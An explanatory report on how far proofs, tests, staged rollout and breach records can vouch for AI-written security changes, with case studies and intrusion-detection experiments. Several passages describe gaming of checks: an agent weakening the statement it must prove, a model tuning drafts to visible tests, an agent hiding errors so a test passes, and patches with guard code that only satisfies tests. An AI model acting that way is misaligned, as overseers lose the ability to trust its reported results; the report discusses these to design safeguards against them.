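Tolmach and Klaus's article, published on 30 September 2026, responds to an argument about the value of AI-written proofs. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had reported asking Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise one of the company's software packages in the formal languages Lean and, sometimes, TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs. Some readers concluded that verification now took only a prompt, while others replied that nobody knew what these proofs verified.

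Tolmach and Klaus write for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in the view that it still needs experts. They accept that the bugs were real and that AI now does much of the proving. In their view, the difficult part is now choosing what to prove, because a proof can be valid but establish the wrong property. Before anyone can verify a queue that several parts of a program share, for instance, someone has to decide whether the aim is to protect memory, keep items in order, or ensure that one user cannot hold up the others, and whether to assume that the computer can run out of memory.

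The case for proofs over tests is also strong. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue that adding more tests can't give the same assurance as a proof. But they take a formal specification as given, so their argument doesn't contradict Tolmach and Klaus. In the paper's experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs for 189 tasks and could prove only 29 of them correct. Another 113 passed every test, but the model could neither prove nor disprove that they were correct. The millions of lines of proof that DeepMind and Anthropic published in the autumn suggest that proofs have since become much easier to produce.

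The best evidence for Tolmach and Klaus's position comes from outside their company. They describe how the team behind the SysMoBench benchmark asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a real system that uses the Raft protocol. Claude returned essentially the model printed in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. The likely reason, according to SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, is that language models have been trained on nearly every TLA+ example online, so they can reproduce a well-known protocol without analysing the code. Formal models written by the leading language models scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code.

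Both sides of the dispute can be right, because finding a bug and proving that none remain require different evidence. Cherny's 16 fixes did not depend on an accurate formal model, since a developer could check each bug in the real code. A claim that the code has no more bugs of some kind depends entirely on the formal model and specification. Tolmach and Klaus add that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove instead of finding the bug. A company can guard against this by having a person approve the specification first and not letting the agent edit it.

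## How much do passing tests and staged release show?

A proof about a firewall rule assumes the real firewall behaves like its mathematical description, and that someone installs the right file on the right machine. A test on the running system needs neither assumption, but it covers only the cases someone tries, and an attacker may choose others. A staged release, which applies a change to a few machines before the rest, extends testing to real users but has much the same weakness.

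### What only a running system can show

Suppose a company narrows its remote-login rule from the whole internet to its support office, 203.0.113.0/24, and a solver proves that the new rule admits nobody else. An engineer could still apply the rule to the wrong server. The firewall's software could interpret a setting differently from the verifier, as with the Arista router that Batfish misread. Many firewalls also let open connections continue after a rule changes, so an intruder who logged in under the old rule might stay connected. The rule could also lock out support staff who work from home if the specification didn't mention them.

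A trial run in a copy of the system can reveal several of these problems without harming anyone. Testers make the change with the tools they would use on the live system, then try connections that should succeed and connections that should fail. The results apply to the live system only as far as the copy resembles it. If another team has added a looser rule to the live server but not to the copy, every test can pass while the live server still accepts connections it should refuse.

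An administrator can also run the new rule on live traffic in a mode that logs its decisions without enforcing them, like the report-only mode that Microsoft's agent uses for new access policies. The log would show that the rule would have refused the staff working from home.

In an attack exercise, testers try to break in as an attacker would. They might ignore the login port and try the database, or take over a computer in the support office. A successful attack proves that the system can be breached, but a failed one is weaker evidence that it is secure, because the result depends on the testers' skill, time and permitted methods.

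### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a configuration makes the wrong decision in a share p of the cases that come up in real use. If n tests are drawn independently from those cases, the chance that they all pass is (1 − p)^n. If p were 1%, 300 tests would all pass only about 4.9% of the time (0.99^300). A higher failure rate would make 300 passes even less likely, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 300 tests with no failures.

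The bound for any number of tests comes from setting the chance of a clean record to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p,  so  p ≈ 3/n
```

| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | about 1 in a million |

The true rate could be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but the tests establish only the bound, and a 1% error rate is high for a firewall. Even at half that rate, a firewall handling a million connections a day would make 5,000 wrong decisions a day, and it would still pass all 300 tests about 22% of the time (0.995^300).

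The tests also have to be independent. Three hundred logins from the same office laptop are closer to one test repeated 300 times. The count starts again whenever the configuration changes, unless someone can show that the change doesn't affect the earlier results.

### Attackers and tuned answers

The bound applies to cases that arrive with their usual frequencies. The rule might also admit 198.51.100.0/24, a range left over from a former contractor. A random IPv4 address falls in that range about once in 16.8 million tries, so three million tests could easily miss it. An attacker who controls one of those addresses would still get through every time.

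The bound also fails if an AI has adjusted its output to the tests. For example, a model might produce 20 drafts, each wrong in 1% of cases but in unrelated ways, and submit the first to pass all 300 tests. Each draft has a 4.9% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.951^20, or about 63%. The submitted draft has the same perfect test record as a single draft that passed, but the record is now weak evidence, because at least one of 20 bad drafts would probably pass.

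That calculation assumes the model cannot read the tests. If it can, it may write a configuration that handles only those cases. The remedy is a final set of tests that the model has never seen and the team uses only once. If the draft fails and the model sees why, the next draft needs a new set.

### Letting a program choose the tests

In an ordinary test, a programmer writes one input and the expected output. In property-based testing, the programmer states a rule that every output must obey and describes the possible inputs, and a program generates the tests. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, give the example of a function that sorts lists. An ordinary test checks that [1, 3, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3], while a property-based test checks, for many random lists, that no number in the result is larger than the one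 after it.

The property that a sorting function's output is in order is too weak by itself. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a faulty function that drops some repeated numbers but always returns its results in order, so it passes this check. The paper adds a second property, that the output must contain the same elements as the input. The test then fails on lists with duplicates, and the testing tool shrinks the failing list to a minimal example.

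For the firewall, the property is the same invariant that a solver would prove:

```
for each generated address a:
    if the firewall accepts a on port 22:
        a must be in 203.0.113.0/24
```

How well this works depends on how the generator picks addresses. Purely random addresses would almost never hit the contractor's old range, but a generator that tries the first and last address of every range in the configuration, and the addresses on either side, would hit it at once.

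A typical fuzzer detects only crashes and similar errors. This is useful for testing software that reads outside data, including configuration files, but it cannot find an open login port, because the firewall is working normally. Fuzzing also cannot show whether a repair for a crash has broken a feature. AutoPatchBench, which Meta (2025) released to test AI repairs of crashes found by fuzzing, therefore adds differential testing, which compares programs that should behave alike.

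Language models can take over the hardest part of property-based testing, which is thinking of properties to test. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 that reads a software package, infers properties from its code and documentation, tests them, and reports the failures it classifies as real bugs. The agent produced 984 reports on 100 Python packages and cost about $5,500 in total.

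The researchers reviewed 50 reports, drawn at random from the 80% that scored best in an automatic screening. They judged 56% to be valid bugs (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and 32% to be valid and worth reporting. Under a stricter ranking, 18 of the 21 top-scoring reports (86%) were valid. One bug was in a tool for CloudFormation, Amazon's infrastructure-as-code service. A function that should have given different inputs different fingerprints gave every list the same fingerprint.

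In another report, the agent flagged a function for calculating the date of Easter because it sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the dates came from a different calendar. The agent had inferred a sensible property that the program was never meant to have. In another run, a test passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that hid errors. When the agent reviewed its work, it noticed this, removed the wrapping and found a bug.

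This experiment could not measure how many bugs the agent missed. Jing and colleagues measured that by planting 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, designed so that generic random inputs would almost never trigger them. When explicitly told to write property-based tests, the models found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%, but when given an open-ended request it tended to stop after exposing a single bug. Different models missed different bugs, and eight models together, using both kinds of instruction, reliably found 99.5%. A company could therefore gain more from running several models than from choosing the best one.

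The benchmark leaves out bugs that depend on the order of network messages or the contents of a database, because random inputs do not trigger them reliably. Such faults matter a great deal in networks, which is a reason to use trial runs as well.

### Patches that pass and still fail

The best measurements of how much a passing security test shows come from AI-written patches. A patch is a change meant to remove a vulnerability from a program, and the usual check is that a known attack no longer works and the existing tests still pass. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a system that keeps attacking after a patch has blocked the first attack. In 41% of runs, a patch that blocked the original attack later failed against another input that exploited the same vulnerability. A tester who stopped after the first blocked attack would have accepted these patches.

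A patch can also block the attack by breaking something. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, describe a fault in a function of the programming language PHP that lists the values between two endpoints. PHP gives each data type a number, such as 5 for a decimal, 6 for text and 7 for an array. The code added the two endpoints' type numbers and treated both endpoints as text if the sum was 12 or more. Two pieces of text add up to 12, but so do a decimal and an array, so PHP tried to read the decimal and the array as text and crashed.

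The developers corrected the condition so that endpoints of mixed types go to the code for numbers. An AI-written patch instead made PHP report an error whenever either endpoint was not text. Both patches stopped the attack and passed the existing tests. But the developers had also written a new test, in which the range from the number 9.9 down to the text "0" should produce ten numbers. The AI's patch fails this test because it reports an error instead.

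Yu and colleagues collected 209 cases in which developers had written such a test along with their fix. More than 40% of the AI-written patches that passed the usual checks failed the developers' new tests. Some of these failures could reflect a difference in design rather than a remaining vulnerability, but a patch that rejects legitimate input is still faulty.

The largest of these studies is 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). It tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six recently disclosed vulnerabilities, in software such as Linux and Chrome, that each required changes in several places to fix. The researchers asked each model for 540 patches per vulnerability, 6,480 in all, and excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked up the official fix. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches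 fall short* breaks down the failures.

| Result | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixed it but changed unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left a way to exploit it | 49.3% |
| Fixed it but added a new vulnerability | 2.3% |
| Left it open and added a new one | 2.2% |

More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were fragile. One vulnerability, in Spring AI, let an attacker's text reach a component that runs it as instructions. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the text, which stops the known attack, but left the dangerous component where other input could reach it. The right repair was to replace that component with a restricted version. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* quotes the researchers describing "fragile guard code that satisfied tests" but did not remove the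 cause. This is the same kind of repair as replacing 0.0.0.0/0 with two ranges that the scanner does not recognise.

The nine sets of instructions for each vulnerability differed in accuracy. The share of clean fixes fell to 15% when the instructions were wrong about the cause or the repair. TechRadar reported in August 2026 that the share was 65% with correct instructions, but 1Password updated the paper in October and now gives 31%. Wrong instructions still clearly do harm, but correct ones seem to help much less than first reported.

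These percentages are less reliable than they look. The blog flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* is a polemic against the company, but it makes some fair technical points about the August version. The models graded the patches themselves, and their grades matched the researchers' in only 65.9% of the cases both assessed. For the Linux vulnerability, the graders treated the official fix as correct, although it contained a bug that the Linux developers corrected in their next change. The models repeated this bug in 248 patches, and the graders detected it in only 24. CyberScoop adds that the study did not include newer models with stronger security skills. The six vulnerabilities were also unusually hard, so 26% is not an estimate for everyday repairs.

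The study has no human baseline either, and human patches often fail too. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) examines official fixes that needed further patches, including some that introduced new vulnerabilities. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) found several flaws for which the official patch was defective but some AI-written patches worked. In one case, AI patches for a flaw in Apache InLong also protected a second deletion path with the same fault, which nobody had reported and was still open in the latest release.

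This evidence shows that blocking one known attack is a poor test of a patch, whether a person or a model wrote it. It doesn't establish which of them writes better patches. Each attempt in 1Password's study cost only two or three dollars, not counting the work of confirming that the patch was right. Anthropic responded to the study by saying that checks should run the patched program rather than only inspect its code, with experts as the final reviewers.

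### A few machines first

Staged release limits the damage from faults that testing missed. A typical release begins with a small group of machines, sometimes called canaries. The team watches them for a set time, then extends the change to larger and larger groups. If error rates or crashes rise, an automatic rollback restores the previous version. A separate rule can limit how much any one change affects, for instance by blocking changes to more than 50 servers or more than one region. Such a limit is especially useful with AI agents, which can make a large change as easily as a small one.

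The size of the first group in a staged release determines which faults it is likely to catch. Ten machines are plenty to catch a change that crashes every machine, but if a change crashes one machine in 1,000, a first group of 100 will have no crashes about 90% of the time (0.999^100).

For security, the bigger problem is that many faults cause no errors. A server with its login port open to the internet works normally, and if no attacker tries the port during the first stage, monitoring will show a healthy release. The team has to monitor the security property itself, for example by raising an alarm when the firewall accepts a login connection from outside the support office. That alarm only goes off after somebody has connected, so it also helps to make regular test connections from outside.

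Rolling back a security change can also be dangerous. If the new rule locks out the support team and the system automatically restores the old one, the port is open to the whole internet again. A safer fallback would block remote login altogether and leave administrators another way in, such as the cloud provider's console.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows. To react quickly to new attacks, it sends its customers' machines small files of detection rules, which it classes as configuration data rather than code. It released one such update on 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, as part of regular operations, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems went into reboot loops.

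According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of a new type of rule listed 21 fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. This did no harm at first because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches any value, so the software never tried to read the missing one. One of the two rules in the July update had a real condition in that field. The software tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its data and crashed the machine.

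Several checks missed the fault. The 12 automated test cases were chosen to represent normal use, and all had a wildcard in the last field. A stress test and several earlier releases to customers also did not reveal the fault. A separate validator checked the new rules, but it was also based on the assumption that the software would supply 21 values.

The 3/n bound failed in this case because a clean record of any length gives no evidence about rules with a condition in the 21st field if no earlier rule had one. A property-based test could have exposed the fault with few test cases. If its generator chose a wildcard for that field half the time, the chance of ten random rules all missing the fault would be about 0.1% (0.5^10). CrowdStrike has since added tests with a non-wildcard condition in every field, fuzzed the faulty component, and made the software check that a value exists before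 reading it.

It also introduced staged release for these files. New rules now go to canaries and then to progressively larger groups, with a waiting period at each stage, and customers can choose when to receive them. The July fault would almost certainly have shown up in the first group, because it crashed machines soon after they received the file. Catching this kind of fault early is especially important because a machine that keeps restarting may not run long enough to receive a fix.

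CrowdStrike does not report that AI wrote the faulty rule. Its analysis describes such rules as the work of its detection engineers.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

On 18 November 2025, many websites that route their traffic through Cloudflare showed error pages for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in a database's permissions. One of its systems estimates whether each visitor is a person or a bot, using a file that lists the traits to consider. A database query produces a new file every five minutes. After the permissions change, the query also covered a second set of tables and returned duplicate entries. The file normally had about 60 entries, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200. The software failed instead of rejecting the new file and keeping the old one.

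Cloudflare was introducing the permissions change gradually, one part of the database cluster at a time. But each new file went to every machine in the network within minutes, whichever part had produced it, so a change to one part could affect the whole network. The gradual rollout also made the fault harder to diagnose, because good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers at first suspected an attack.

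An automated test detected the problem at 11:31 UTC, three minutes after customers saw the first errors, but the engineers did not stop producing new files until 14:24. They sent out an older file, and most traffic was back to normal by 14:30. No automatic rollback took place because nothing had linked the alarm to the change that caused it.

Some machines ran an older version of the software, which kept working but scored every visitor as a bot. Customers who block bots would have turned away many genuine visitors, and monitoring only for crashes would not have detected the fault.

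Cloudflare says it will check files from its own systems as strictly as files from users, and add more switches for turning features off everywhere at once. It doesn't say that AI wrote the change, so neither this outage nor CrowdStrike's is evidence about AI-written configurations. Both outages show how a small, routine change can get past experienced teams. ThousandEyes, which monitors internet services, notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December.

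Both companies had a good reason to release updates quickly. Attackers change their methods fast, and machines that receive a new detection rule a day late are exposed for that day. A reasonable compromise is to shorten the stages for urgent changes but keep the first one, since even a few minutes on a small group of machines would have caught a fault like CrowdStrike's.

### Official guidance

In its 2024 guide to secure development for generative AI, the US standards agency NIST does not distinguish between human-written and AI-generated source code, because it holds that developers should check all code for vulnerabilities before using it. NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, also covers configurations. It calls for testing changes before completing them and, for more sensitive systems, analysing their effect on security in a separate test environment.

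In October 2024, three months after the CrowdStrike outage, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and Australia's cyber security centre published advice on safe software deployment. It recommends that companies use a new version internally first, then release it to a small group of customers, and only then more widely. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises developers to automate security tests where they can, test continually, and plan for flaws that get through. This advice applies equally to AI-written changes, but leaves organisations to decide how much testing is enough.

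### Checks for one firewall change

For the change that narrows remote login to the support office, a sensible order puts cheap checks first and leaves anything that touches real users until last:

1. Before the AI writes anything, a person states who must be able to connect, who must not, and which attackers the rule should stop. The AI cannot edit this statement.
2. A syntax check and a static scanner look for known mistakes.
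3. A solver checks both halves of the statement against all the rules on the server, not just the new one. The team treats "unknown" as a failure.
4. A network verifier looks for other routes to the server, including routes that traffic would take if a link failed.
5. An engineer plants a fault, such as an extra address range, to confirm that the checks in steps 3 and 4 notice it.
6. In a copy of the system, testers try addresses that the AI has not seen in any test. They include the edges of the range, so 203.0.113.0 and 203.0.113.255 must get through, while 203.0.112.255 and 203.0.114.0 must not. They also try other ports.
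7. Someone who did not work on the change tries to get in by any permitted method.
8. A second person approves the exact file, and the deployment tool refuses any other version.
9. The rule runs in record-only mode on live traffic, if the firewall allows it, to find legitimate users whom it would lock out.
10. The team applies the rule to one server and closes existing connections. Unless an administrator confirms within ten minutes that access still works, the server blocks remote login and leaves only the console.
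11. The team extends the rule to the other servers in stages. An alarm sounds if any of them accepts a login from outside the office, and test connections from outside continue after the release.

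## How well do past breaches prepare a system for new attacks?

Several of the checks on a firewall change depend on someone's idea of what an attacker will try. Past breaches are an obvious source of such ideas, and developers can use them in three ways. Accounts of breaches in a language model's training text can influence the configurations it writes. Developers can use recorded attacks to train a detector, a program that monitors a running system and raises an alarm when it detects signs of an attack. Testers can replay old attacks against a new system.

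How well records of past breaches prepare a system for new attacks depends on how they are used. A model trained on accounts of servers taken over through port 22, a login port, might learn to restrict access to it. That restriction also stops outsiders using unrecorded methods, because their connections never reach the login program. A detector has to recognise the attack, which is harder if its training data contains nothing similar. If a past attack is replayed as a test and fails, the result gives little information about other attacks.

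### What breach records leave out

Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, publishes yearly statistics from its cases. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025. For espionage and for North Korean IT workers, the median was 122 days. These figures cover only intrusions that somebody found, so those still hidden can't raise the medians. SecurityWeek reports that victims detected 52% of the breaches themselves and learned of 34% from an outsider.

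Investigators who find a break-in may not learn how it began. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Mandiant's breakdown of entry routes covers only cases where it could identify the route. Intruders who erase the logs may therefore be missing from the breakdown.

A breach that a company doesn't disclose may not appear in any public record, and each collection of breach data reflects who contributes to it. In Mandiant's cases, exploits (attacks that use a flaw in software) have been the most common way in for six years in a row. The telecoms company Verizon combines data from police forces, incident-response firms and others in its annual report. In that report, exploits overtook stolen credentials only in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). A system that learned from Verizon's earlier reports would have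 ranked the two threats differently from one that learned from Mandiant's cases.

Breach records also omit the systems that nobody broke into, so they can make a harmless setting look dangerous. A setting used by 60% of breached companies may not raise the risk of a breach if 60% of all companies use it.

Records of past breaches cannot include a method that nobody has used yet, and new flaws can do damage before anyone lists them. Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026) gives Mandiant's estimate of the average time to exploit a flaw as minus seven days, which means attackers routinely start before a patch or public warning exists.

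### Advice from before the training cutoff

A language model is trained on text collected up to a certain date, its training cutoff, so it has no information about later flaws unless someone supplies it or lets the model search. By Mandiant's count, the three flaws that attackers used most often to break in during 2025 were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle EBS and Microsoft SharePoint. Their official identifiers, listed by SecurityWeek, all start with CVE-2025. A model with a cutoff at the end of 2024 would probably have no information about any of them, and could recommend a vulnerable version as up to date.

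Suppose version 4.2 of a database program is the newest when a model's training data ends. Two months later, researchers find a serious flaw in it, and the developers fix it in version 4.3. The model may still write `version = "4.2"` into a template, which was correct when its training text was written. The template passes a syntax check, and a solver may prove that only the support office can reach the database, because the proof does not depend on the version. But anyone who takes over a computer in that office can exploit the flaw.

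Security settings go out of date too. A provider may change the default for a setting that a template omits, or experts may stop trusting an encryption method, while the model still writes configurations based on the old default or advice. A recent training cutoff probably reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because much of the text about a long-established product describes older versions.

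A deployment system can check versions without relying on the model's knowledge by comparing each version in a template with a current list of vulnerable software and rejecting any match. CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited is a good place to start. The system has to keep checking after deployment because new flaws may be found in versions already in use.

### The average and the weakest point

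Developers often summarise a detector's performance on recorded attacks as an average. If attack family i makes up a share wᵢ of the attacks, and the detector catches a share dᵢ of that family, then

```
average detection = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + ... + wₖdₖ
```

where the shares add up to 1. Here is an invented example for a company that recorded 1,000 attacks last year:

| Attack family | Share of attacks | Detection rate | Contribution to the average |
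|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding a server with traffic | 70% | 99% | 69.3% |
| Scanning for open ports | 25% | 96% | 24.0% |
| Guessing passwords | 5% | 40% | 2.0% |
| All | 100% | | 95.3% |

The average is high mainly because the most common attacks are easy to detect. An attacker who knows the detection rates and can choose any of these methods will guess passwords, so the detection rate against this attacker is 40%, the lowest dᵢ.

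A new family isn't in the sum at all. Suppose attackers start using stolen login tokens, which let them in without a password, and the detector catches only 10% of these attacks. Last year's average is still 95.3%, and would be the same if the detector caught none of them. If the new family makes up a share q of next year's attacks, and the old ones keep their relative proportions, the new average is

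```
(1 − q) × 95.3% + q × 10%
```

which is about 78% if q is 20%.

Sommer and Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that machine learning is better at finding activity similar to what it has seen before than at finding the new activity people often want an intrusion detector to catch.

### How a defence changes the attacks

The shares in the formula can change because attackers respond to defences. Suppose the company improves its detection of password guessing from 40% to 99%. On last year's attacks, the average rises to about 98%. But password guessing no longer works, so the 50 attackers who relied on it switch to stolen tokens, and the detector catches only 10% of these attackers. The real average is then 69.3% + 24.0% + 0.5% = 93.8%, lower than before the improvement.

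The improvement may still have been worthwhile. Before it, 30 of the 50 password guessers got through. Stolen tokens are harder to obtain, and if only 20 of the 50 can get them, 18 will get through. A defence can therefore help by making attacks harder, even if it pushes the remaining attackers towards methods it can't detect.

Something similar may have happened with phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving them access. SecurityWeek reports that email phishing fell from 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022 to 6% in 2025, while voice phishing rose to second place with 11%. Verizon's (2026) explanation is that people have become more alert to fraudulent emails, so attackers have turned to text messages and calls, where their success rate is 40% higher. The figures fit this explanation but don't prove it, because email phishing's share would also fall if other kinds of attack grew.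 Whatever the cause, a detector trained only on emails from 2022 would not detect phishing by phone.

### Four detectors and six attack families

Researchers can't test a detector on attacks that don't exist yet, but they can hide a known type of attack, called a held-out attack family, during training and then test the detector on it. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) used this method to examine a common shortcut, which is to alter known attacks slightly and treat them as stand-ins for new ones. Zaro had planned to use the shortcut and added the held-out families only to confirm that it worked, but found that it didn't.

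The data came from a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of network traffic recorded over five days. Each record describes a flow, or exchange between two machines, with 82 numbers such as duration and packet sizes. Zaro removed 384,774 records, almost all of them exact duplicates, which left about 1.7 million. The attacks belonged to six families: denial of service (DoS), which overloads a server; distributed denial of service (DDoS), which does so from many machines; port scans; password guessing; botnets (networks of hijacked computers); and attacks on websites.

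Zaro trained four detectors to separate attacks from normal traffic. Two of them, random forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests to the numbers in a flow's record. The other two, 1D-CNN and FT-Transformer, are small neural networks. Each detector scores every flow and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Zaro set the thresholds so that each detector would wrongly flag 1% of harmless flows (a 1% false-positive rate).

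At that rate, a million harmless flows a day cause 10,000 false alarms. If the day's traffic also includes 100 attack flows and the detector catches 76 of them, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is real. An operator therefore can't just lower the threshold until the detector catches every attack.

For the altered attacks, Zaro changed only the 42 of the 82 numbers that an attacker can influence, such as the size and timing of packets. The changes at most roughly doubled a typical value. Zaro used several methods to search for changes that would avoid an alarm, and took each detector's worst result. For the held-out test, Zaro retrained each detector without one family, tested it on that family, and repeated this for all six. The results below are averages over five runs.

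| Detector | Known attacks | Altered known attacks | Held-out families (average) | Worst held-out family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 76.2% | 48.1% (port scans) |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.2% | 4.2% (password guessing) |
| 1D-CNN | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% | 0.0% (password guessing) |
| FT-Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% | 2.3% (password guessing) |

Scores on the altered attacks overestimated performance on new attack families by 24 to 72 percentage points. They also couldn't show which tree-based detector was better, because random forest and XGBoost scored the same on the altered attacks but very differently on the held-out families.

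Proving that a detector withstands small changes to known attacks does not show that it will catch new kinds of attack. Zaro used a solver to look for permitted changes that would hide a sample of known attacks from the two tree-based detectors. The solver proved that no such change existed for at least 99.8% of the sample. Random forest still missed about half of the port scans when its training data included none. The proof did not cover those scans because they were not small changes to any known attack.

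The one big success was DDoS. All four detectors caught every DDoS flow without having seen that family, probably because it resembles the DoS attacks that were still in the training data. When DoS was held out instead, with DDoS in the training data, the tree-based detectors caught about 98% of it, but the neural networks caught only 4%.

Chance also affected the results. FT-Transformer detected 88.2% of unseen botnet flows in one run and none in the other four, although the runs differed only in the random choices made in sampling and training. A company that tested its detector only once could have got either result.

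The averages in the table give each attack family equal weight. Weighting by number of flows instead raises random forest's average from 76.2% to 85.1% and XGBoost's from 40.2% to 70.0%, because most of the flows are DoS or DDoS, which both detectors catch easily. A reader who sees only the average therefore needs to know which weights it uses.

### Later traffic and other networks

In Zaro's main experiment, the training and test records came from the same days, and often from the same attack, which makes known attacks easier to recognise. Zaro therefore repeated the experiment with the earliest 70% of each family for training and the latest 30% for testing, and again on a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Neither repeat included FT-Transformer, and the one on the second dataset used three runs instead of five.

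| Test | Detector | Altered known attacks | Held-out families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-ordered | Random forest | 98.5% | 69.6% |
| Time-ordered | XGBoost | 98.2% | 37.2% |
| Time-ordered | 1D-CNN | 80.3% | 18.2% |
| Second dataset | Random forest | 99.8% | 83.3% |
| Second dataset | XGBoost | 99.1% | 71.0% |
| Second dataset | 1D-CNN | 96.3% | 28.5% |

The gap appears in every row, but its size depends heavily on the dataset. XGBoost missed 60% of the held-out attacks on the first dataset and 29% on the second. In the time-ordered test, the false-positive rate also rose from 1% to about 1.5%, so an operator would have had to handle about 50% more false alarms.

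In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) set a harder test with the CIC-IDS2017 dataset. They trained detectors on the traffic from Monday to Thursday and tested them on Friday's, which contained DDoS attacks, port scans and botnet traffic. The best detector, a random forest, caught 28.1% of the attacks, and another, LightGBM, caught about 8%.

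The researchers then replayed all 703,000 of Friday's flows to LightGBM in order, in 20 equal parts. During the DDoS attack, between 46% and 99% of the flows in each part were malicious, and LightGBM caught at most 0.5% of those. It still tended to give attacks higher scores than harmless flows, but nearly all the scores were below the threshold. A lower threshold might have worked, but choosing the right one would have required knowing which of Friday's flows were attacks.

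These results are much worse than Zaro's, whose detectors caught all the DDoS flows without being trained on that family. One likely reason is that Zaro's training data included normal traffic and other attacks from the same day. Another is that Zaro accepted a false-positive rate of 1%, while LightGBM's on Friday was about 0.02%. If the first reason matters more, Zaro's figures may be too optimistic for a detector running on traffic from days not in its training data.

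Bouke and colleagues also held two attack families out of training, and their detectors caught none of the 159 flows in those families. This failure did not show up in the usual summary scores. The test contained 182,177 harmless flows, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right 99.9% of the time.

A detector can also lose accuracy when it is moved to another network. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest on each of two datasets. Its accuracy was 95.08% and 99.79% on the dataset it had trained on, but below 40% on the other. Part of the drop came from the test itself, because the detectors could use only the seven features the datasets had in common. Logistic regression, a simpler method, scored 77.8% in one direction, but about 78% of the records were attacks,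 so flagging every record would have done as well.

All these datasets are benchmarks, which differ from a company's live traffic. In UNSW-NB15, one field, which limits how many routers a packet may cross, separates attacks from normal traffic almost perfectly. Bouke and colleagues attribute this to the laboratory where the traffic was generated. A detector could score well on this dataset by learning to recognise the laboratory's equipment.

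Each run of Zaro's experiment had only 32 flows of website attacks and 221 of botnet traffic, too few for conclusions about those families. Some of the altered records may not correspond to packets that anyone could send. The neural networks were small, and larger ones might behave differently. Held-out families are also an imperfect substitute for new attacks. A port scan held out of training is new to the detector, but the people who chose the 82 features knew about port scans. A method unknown to them might not show up in any of those features.

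### Known methods still work

How much this matters depends on how often real attackers do something new, and most of the evidence suggests that they seldom need to. Google says the vast majority of successful intrusions in Mandiant's cases still result from human and systemic failures. In Verizon's data, 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a software flaw, and many organisations leave such flaws open long after a fix is available. According to Help Net Security, organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon warns that AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. A system that learned only to close known flaws quickly would therefore prevent a lot of harm.

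Attackers who use AI also seem to rely on familiar methods. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared the activity of accounts banned by Anthropic with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. Anthropic says the sample was 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Verizon's report included some of the results, and TechTarget gives the main one, that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques.

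This sample has the same gaps as other breach records. It includes only attackers whom Anthropic caught, and attackers with unusual methods may be harder to catch. A catalogue of known techniques is also poorly suited to counting unknown ones. The sample period ended in March 2026, before the release of the strongest current models.

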